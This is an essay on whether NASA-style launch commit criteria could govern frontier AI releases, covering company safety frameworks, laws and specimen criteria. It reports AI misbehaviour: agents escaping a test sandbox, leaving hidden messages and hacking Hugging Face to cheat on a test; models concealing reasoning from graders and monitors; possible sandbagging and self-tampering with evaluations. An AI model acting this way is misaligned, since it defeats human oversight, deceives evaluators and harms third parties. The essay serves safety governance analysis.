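All three frameworks now allow a company to take its competitors' models into account. Google reasons that if another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, a dangerous user can use that one instead, so Google's release adds little risk. The risk that a release adds is called its *marginal risk*.

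When OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025, it said that before lowering its safeguards it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision. Bryan O'Connor similarly wanted a higher authority to decide on the Shuttle's foam in 2006.

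Anthropic's broader defence is that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful ones could no longer study the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but wanted to prepare for it.

This argument has some merit, because withholding a model does not prevent someone else from releasing a worse one, whereas a rocket kept on the pad endangers nobody. But every company can use the argument at once. Suppose one unprotected model gives attackers a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a second raises it to only 1.1 percent, since most attackers would need just one. If two companies each expect the other to release, each calculates that its own model adds 0.1 percentage points. Their calculations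 add up to 0.2 points, but together they have created a risk of 1.1 percent.

Anthropic has also promised to be stricter if it has "clear evidence" that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. NASA's 1988 weather criteria used almost the same words, but they required the officer to have clear and convincing evidence before saying "go", while Anthropic's clause requires clear evidence before the company has to wait. That evidence may be hard to get, because a company rarely knows what its rivals are about to finish.

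Critics doubt that such loose promises bind anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found its structure more sensible than the previous version's. But the sections on safeguards generally didn't set a level of assurance for the company to meet, and the commentary concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported the criticism alongside a Financial Times story that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

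On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported a delay of six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work. The announcement does not seem to have put off investors, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped.

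Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may consider pausing even when none of its commitments requires it, which gives managers the same freedom as the "good sense rule" in the Shuttle's weather criteria. The six-week pause is evidence that a developer can delay a release despite competition. Unlike a countdown hold, which ends when a particular reading returns to its limits, the pause is defined only by its length. To judge it, outsiders would need to know which safeguards have to be working before the January release, and whether the date will move if they are not.

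### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored all twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the process.

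The scores ran from 8 percent to 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve frameworks would score only 52 percent. So the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, but about half of what the criteria required was missing from all the frameworks.

Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they were willing to tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for dangers they had not thought of. In a launch criterion, the risk number would be the limit and the pause would be the action. NASA also had trouble searching for unforeseen dangers, as the *Columbia* accident showed.

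The scores measure documents rather than behaviour, so they could miss careful work that a company never wrote down, or reward an excellent policy that it ignores. The scores also cover the 2025 frameworks, which predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version. Little has changed on the first gap, at least. The test in Anthropic's 2026 policy is whether the benefits justify the risks, and in Google's it is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but neither policy gives a figure.

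### What the law requires

The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but GovAI notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. By the end of 2026, some developers are legally required to have one.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks; the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |
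| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The EU's maximum fine is higher, at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first that any American state has required of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar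 on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of these laws sets a numerical no-go for a release, such as a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Their numbers determine which models and dangers they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

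The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes nearest to a launch criterion. Under the code, a developer must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and should not go ahead if the model exceeds it. The developer still chooses the level. A rocket company licensed by the FAA also writes its own launch criteria, but it must derive them from the law's numerical limits on public risk and cannot adopt different limits in response to a competitor.

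A legal duty to follow a published framework can discourage developers from making strict promises, because breaking a precise limit is much easier to detect than failing to keep risk "acceptable". If the Illinois auditors compare each developer only with its own framework, the developer with the vaguest framework may pass most easily.

The laws have nevertheless changed what companies examine. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service. The EU's code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, and it reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the new legal requirements.

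### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

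A model may be in use inside a company for months before release, and the assessors could check what happened in that time, which an outsider who sees only the finished product cannot do. The assessors can also publish what they find. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, and its assessors work within an agreed scope.

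But neither company's framework gives the assessors a vote on a release. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and at OpenAI the company's leaders do. The assessors are therefore in a similar position to O'Connor on STS-121, who could object publicly but not stop the launch. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no regulator behind it that can order a company to change, so it relies on its reputation and the access that the companies agreed to give.

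The timing of outside review can weaken it further. Anthropic's policy has a separate procedure for outside experts to comment on its risk reports. The company must use it if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to get their comments before the board and the trust finish their own review, but does not yet require this, so customers could be using a model before the reviewers have finished reading the report.

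## Whether launch commit criteria would work for frontier AI

If anyone could write launch commit criteria for AI, they would give developers a fixed result that stops a release, which their frameworks lack. The simplest way to find out whether this is possible is to draft a few and see what problems arise.

### Three specimen criteria

The criteria below are illustrations, and all their numbers are invented. They are for a hypothetical company about to release a model with strong hacking abilities. Customers will reach the model through the company's own servers, and safeguards are meant to stop them from using it for attacks.

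| Part of the form | AI-1: test results | AI-2: working tests | AI-3: active safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Of 40 unpublished break-in exercises, the number the model completes while outside testers try to get round its safeguards | An older model's score on the same exercises; digital fingerprints of the tested model and the one due for release | Each server group's response to 50 plainly forbidden requests |
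| Limit | No more than 2 | The older model, known to solve about 30 with its safeguards off, solves at least 25; the fingerprints match | All 50 blocked |
| Period | 30 days after testing, or until anyone changes the model or its safeguards | From the first test until release | Every hour, from the day before release until the company withdraws the model |
| Action | Hold the release, improve the safeguards, repeat with new exercises | Treat the AI-1 result as missing and hold the release | Cut off the affected servers automatically |
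| Decider | The head of testing, who does not report to anyone responsible for the release date | A second testing team | The safety engineer on duty, who must approve any restart |
| Waiver | Only by the board, in writing, before testing begins | None | None |

AI-1 allows two successes because a limit of zero would stop too many safe models. Suppose specialists think a model is dangerous if it can complete one in five of these exercises despite its safeguards. If the exercises are independent, such a model has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. A much safer model that completes one in 50 would fail about 5 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent under a limit of zero. The company must improve the safeguards before it tries again, because if it repeated the test up to ten times without changing them, the dangerous model would have about an 8 percent chance of passing at least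 once.

AI-2 checks that the test itself is working. If a software fault keeps every model from completing the exercises, the new model will look safe, but the older model's score will drop too, which exposes the fault. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights. It changes if any weight changes, so the company cannot test one version and release another. A failed check counts against release. NASA had a similar rule for the Shuttle's minimum air temperature, which depended on wind and humidity. If the humidity instruments were broken, the launch team had to use the strictest limits, which were those for the driest air.

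The second testing team should also find out who built the tests. A 2026 forum essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, points out that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software evaluating it because time was short. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a model with bad aims could tamper with its own tests. The essay proposes that a separate team check any such work with a different model or without AI.

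The requests in AI-3 are deliberately easy to recognise, because a failure should mean a filter is off or a server is running the wrong version. The second fault is realistic because Anthropic has released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, is for a few trusted partners.

### The case for criteria

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare the loss of *Challenger* with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They find four conditions that lead organisations towards disaster: pressure to produce, confidence based on earlier successes, a structure that keeps safety information from the people who need it, and overseers who have grown too close to the organisations they oversee. They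 argue that AI companies have all four.

They recommend releasing a model in stages and requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage. If a release goes ahead unless someone proves it will fail, the company puts its staff in the same position as Thiokol's engineers in 1986. They also want the people who can halt a model to be independent of those who can ship it, and want objections answered in writing. Earlier releases can serve as precedents, but each more capable generation needs its own evidence.

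Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, and they accept that these show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also warn that drift happens while people are following rules, so adding more rules is unlikely to be enough. A list of limits for AI releases would have the same weakness. NASA had a formal launch constraint on its booster seals and waived it six times through its normal procedures. The lines in the specimens on who decides and who can waive a limit therefore matter at least as much as the numbers.

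When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, one critic wanted each of the four groups involved in a risky decision, including the safety staff, to have a veto and an emergency button to halt work at once. The critic argued that a veto would have saved *Challenger*, because the engineers could only advise. But George Hardy of NASA said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company had something close to a veto, and its managers gave it up under pressure. A veto would have worked that night if it had belonged to Boisjoly or Thompson. At an AI company, it should belong to someone whose manager cannot tell them to set aside their technical judgment.

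*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) describes a related warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page. Companies know that models sometimes obey these instructions, yet they let models take consequential actions with less and less human checking because it has worked so far. Rehberger thinks they mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security. Managers made the same mistake with the Shuttle's foam. A criterion like AI-1 would require a fresh attempt to break the safeguards before each release, even if there had been no incidents in the previous year.

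In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Hospitals treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. If wrongly dismissing a danger could kill billions of people, Price argues, those who want to dismiss it should have to meet a much higher standard than those who want to take it seriously.

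### Limits without a formula

NASA could calculate many of its limits. The compartment around the Shuttle's engines needed about 75 pounds of nitrogen a minute and normally received about 110. NASA's engineers set the minimum pressures by assuming the lower flow and a worst-case leak. Nobody has an equation that uses three successes on AI-1 to predict how many hospitals would be damaged, and the "one in five" behind AI-1's limit was a guess.

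*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. AI companies use a model's abilities as a substitute for such figures, but abilities don't account for how many people want to misuse the model or how well their targets are defended. Many safeguards are also too new for anyone to know how often they fail.

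Price replies that this is a difference of degree. NASA had no large trial of cold booster joints either, and its managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. People have to use rough estimates when they can't avoid a decision. NASA's 41.3°F minimum before fuelling matched the coldest 1 percent of days at the launch site, which engineers used when they assessed the vehicle's design. It did not come from a particular failure either.

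An AI company could likewise forbid operating outside conditions it has already tested. But a new frontier model is usually more capable than anything before it, so a strict version of this rule would stop every release. A looser version might limit customers to the tasks and tools that testers had covered with the new model.

Lightning is a more hopeful comparison. NASA adopted thorough limits only after losing a rocket, but *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* explains that an expert panel now works out the reasons for them. NASA reports that no launch vehicle has intercepted or triggered lightning since it began applying the criteria rigorously after 1987. A similar panel could probably make progress on AI hacking, because exercises can closely resemble real attacks. Sabotage of research by a model would be harder, because there are few confirmed cases to study. If the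 first serious AI accident is bad enough, there will also be no chance to improve the rules afterward.

Launch criteria for AI would also need a maximum acceptable risk. Price suggests one serious accident in 10 million commercial flights as a very crude upper bound for AI that could threaten the whole species. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure. A company worried about single harmful answers could run 30 million test conversations. But it can release a new model to the whole world only once, so a criterion this strict would always mean "no-go" for risks to the species. When people ask "When do you want us to launch – never?", Price answers that the estimated chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish what evidence would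 be enough for a "go".

### Models that notice a test

Unlike a thermometer reading before a launch, a model's behaviour may change if the model thinks it is being tested. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in one training episode the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the grader but did not write that reasoning in its working notes.

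A model can suspect that it is being tested without cheating. But a model that recognised AI-1 could fail all 40 exercises on purpose. That would invalidate the calculation that gave a dangerous model less than a 1 percent chance of passing, because the calculation assumed that each exercise was a separate chance to catch the model. The Shuttle's temperature sensors had the same weakness on STS-51-F, when one kind of fault affected them all. Testing the older model in AI-2 would not reveal this, because that model might solve its 30 exercises as usual.

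Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic, for example, replayed a week of real requests from its own staff's coding agents to Mythos Preview, according to jc-aiwiki. Developers can also measure something other than the model's answers. OpenAI runs detectors on its models' internal activity for each fragment of text and passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. A stricter AI-2 might also count a test as broken if the model suspected too often that it was being tested. But at a rate of 29 percent, even a generous limit could invalidate a company's main tests, and the company would then need other evidence for a "go".

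Models' written reasoning has been a useful second source of evidence, because models often state their plans in it, but it may be getting less reliable. In November 2026, Mills reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If a launch team's sensors got worse with each new rocket, the team would have to require a larger safety margin each time or stop launching.

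### Danger before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of the models working as agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, broke into systems at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

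The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave messages in a shared software service. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to take part.

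None of the three sample criteria would have applied, because nobody was releasing anything. OpenAI had not extended its public models' safeguards to these tests, and it was not running its monitors on them. It later found that its public software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during such tests more than 100-fold. Its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face if they had been running.

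People at OpenAI had also seen a warning in late May, when one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the messages were. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the hacking tests resumed. The alert that exposed the intrusion came on July 19, 68 days after the first message. NASA had also gone ahead once the Shuttle's fuel sensors began working again, although it could not explain the fault. A criterion for restarting the tests could have required someone to explain how the agents had reached the internet.

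Most of these details come from OpenAI. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

By November, the worry extended to whole generations of models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. We can't tell from the report how common each view is, because the sources are anonymous and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow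 releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

If Anthropic is right about that, a company needs criteria well before release. It could apply one set of criteria before a model gets tools during training, another before staff use it, a third before customers do, and the strictest before anyone publishes the weights. NASA split its decisions for Artemis II in much the same way.

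Anthropic has tried an early check of this kind. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, jc-aiwiki reports. Checking this early makes sense because nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic described involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But a day is very little time to find behaviour that OpenAI's staff took weeks to recognise.

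Criteria for training also need a forecast. If a company stops training only when a model has become dangerous, it already has a dangerous model that someone could steal or misuse. The Shuttle's weather officer had to forecast the wind at liftoff, and a testing team could similarly estimate what a model will be able to do by the next check.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like a launch criterion. When its monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing. But the monitoring system may take up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could have an hour to act. During the July incident, one agent gave another a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, as they did on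 the Shuttle in the last seconds before liftoff.

### Rivals who do not wait

Delaying a Shuttle launch gave no competitor a reason to launch something more dangerous. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 partly because it worried about pausing alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which covered OpenAI's August announcement of its own slowdown.

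A company deciding whether to hold a release, as NASA holds a countdown, should compare how much the hold reduces the danger from its own model with how much it adds to the danger from others. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model now carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and that two months' work would halve it. The hold would then reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a careless rival takes the lead in those two months, and that this would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The hold would then add 0.2 points of risk, so the company should still wait. It should release if the hold would add more risk than it removes. A manager who cites competition without estimating either effect has not shown which case applies.

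The forum essay about Apollo argues that caution can even help a company win. NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967 and still reached the Moon first, while the Soviet Union, according to the essay, pressed on and never got there. But the Soviet Union also stopped crewed flights for about 18 months after Vladimir Komarov died in the first crewed Soyuz that April. The comparison shows that a program can pause for a long time and still win, but not that pausing helps it win.

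OpenAI provides better evidence that a hold is possible. It suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on August 26. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the aim should be enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. A countdown hold works the same way. Axios doubted that market pressure would allow enough time, and a company acting alone cannot remove that doubt. A law that applied the same criteria to every developer in a country would help, although it would not bind developers elsewhere.

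### Who holds the waiver

A company that writes its own criteria can loosen them when they become inconvenient. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the certification of the 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the safety work the agency was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. The paper recommends outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for access or money.

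One difficulty is that the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. NASA had a similar problem, since outsiders rarely knew the Shuttle as well as its engineers did. But an outsider can hold a company to a limit without being able to write it. An inspector with ordinary technical skills could compare the two fingerprints in AI-2 or send the 50 requests in AI-3. Only AI-1 needs specialists, and a company could have its experts explain the model to outsiders and then let them choose the exercises.

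The power to grant waivers is the most important one to take away from the company. NASA's managers could not waive the Shuttle's weather limits, and any change to the lightning section required coordination with the Air Force's range safety office. Private rocket companies write their own criteria too, but their FAA licences require them to follow those criteria. In the specimen, letting the board waive AI-1 is a compromise, because the board answers to shareholders who may gain from a release but has to decide before anyone knows the score. A regulator or an independent panel would be better, once one has the expertise and the legal power.

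### Telling learning from drift

Even honest companies will have to revise their criteria often. Barkett and colleagues suggest examining which events the revisions follow. A company that is learning would change its rules after new safety information, making its thresholds more precise or stricter. One that is drifting would change them after competitive events, with looser wording and more permanent allowances for what rivals do.

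Here is a rough attempt to apply the test to five of the changes to the companies' policies:

| Change | Direction | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full assessments up to six months apart instead of three | Looser | Teams had been favouring frequent tests over thorough ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards may change if a rival releases a similar model | Looser | The change is itself about competition |
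| Anthropic, May 2025: narrower standard for protection against theft | Looser | Anthropic released a model under the standard eight days later |
| Anthropic, February 2026: strictest requirements become recommendations for the whole industry | Looser | Anthropic cited its experience and the risk of pausing alone |
| OpenAI, August 2026: stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Stricter | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results |

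The last change looks like learning, and OpenAI's 2025 clause looks like drift. The direction of a change is not enough to classify it. The October 2024 change, for example, lengthened an interval, which may allow better tests. The other two changes are harder to classify because either learning or competition could explain them.

A new model often brings safety information and a commercial reason to hurry in the same week, so the two explanations will often predict the same date for a change. Five prominent changes are also a poor sample. A fairer study would include every revision and have people judge the direction of each one without knowing the company or the date. Barkett and colleagues say the existing evidence fits either explanation.

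### What could transfer, and when

| NASA practice | For AI developers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A written limit, action, decider and rationale | Now | It requires agreement, not new science, and the company can improve the numbers later |
| Proof of safety before going ahead | Now | OpenAI already does this for its most serious alerts |
| Separate authority to halt | Now | A company can change who reports to whom |
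| Waivers settled before the results | Now | It costs little except flexibility |
| Automatic cutoffs | Now for simple faults, later for deception | A missing filter is easy to detect, but a hidden plan is not |
| Limits derived from how failures happen | Later | Researchers need more evidence linking test results to harm |
| A numerical limit on public risk | Later | Nobody can yet measure most of the risk well enough to enforce one |
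| Safety from several sensors that agree | Not in NASA's form | A model that recognises one test may recognise them all |
| One final countdown | Not at all | Serious harm can begin during training |
| A safe place to wait | Not at all | Someone can steal a model that is on hold, and rivals keep working |

The practices marked "now" would not have to be right the first time. NASA's controllers tested their rules in a simulator, where Bales learned that an abort had been the wrong call. An AI company could test its draft criteria on models it has already built, since it knows much of what happened with them afterward. If the criteria would have cleared the research model behind the Hugging Face incident to run with tools, they are too weak. If they would have stopped every model the company has released, the company should either change the limits or explain why those releases were mistakes.
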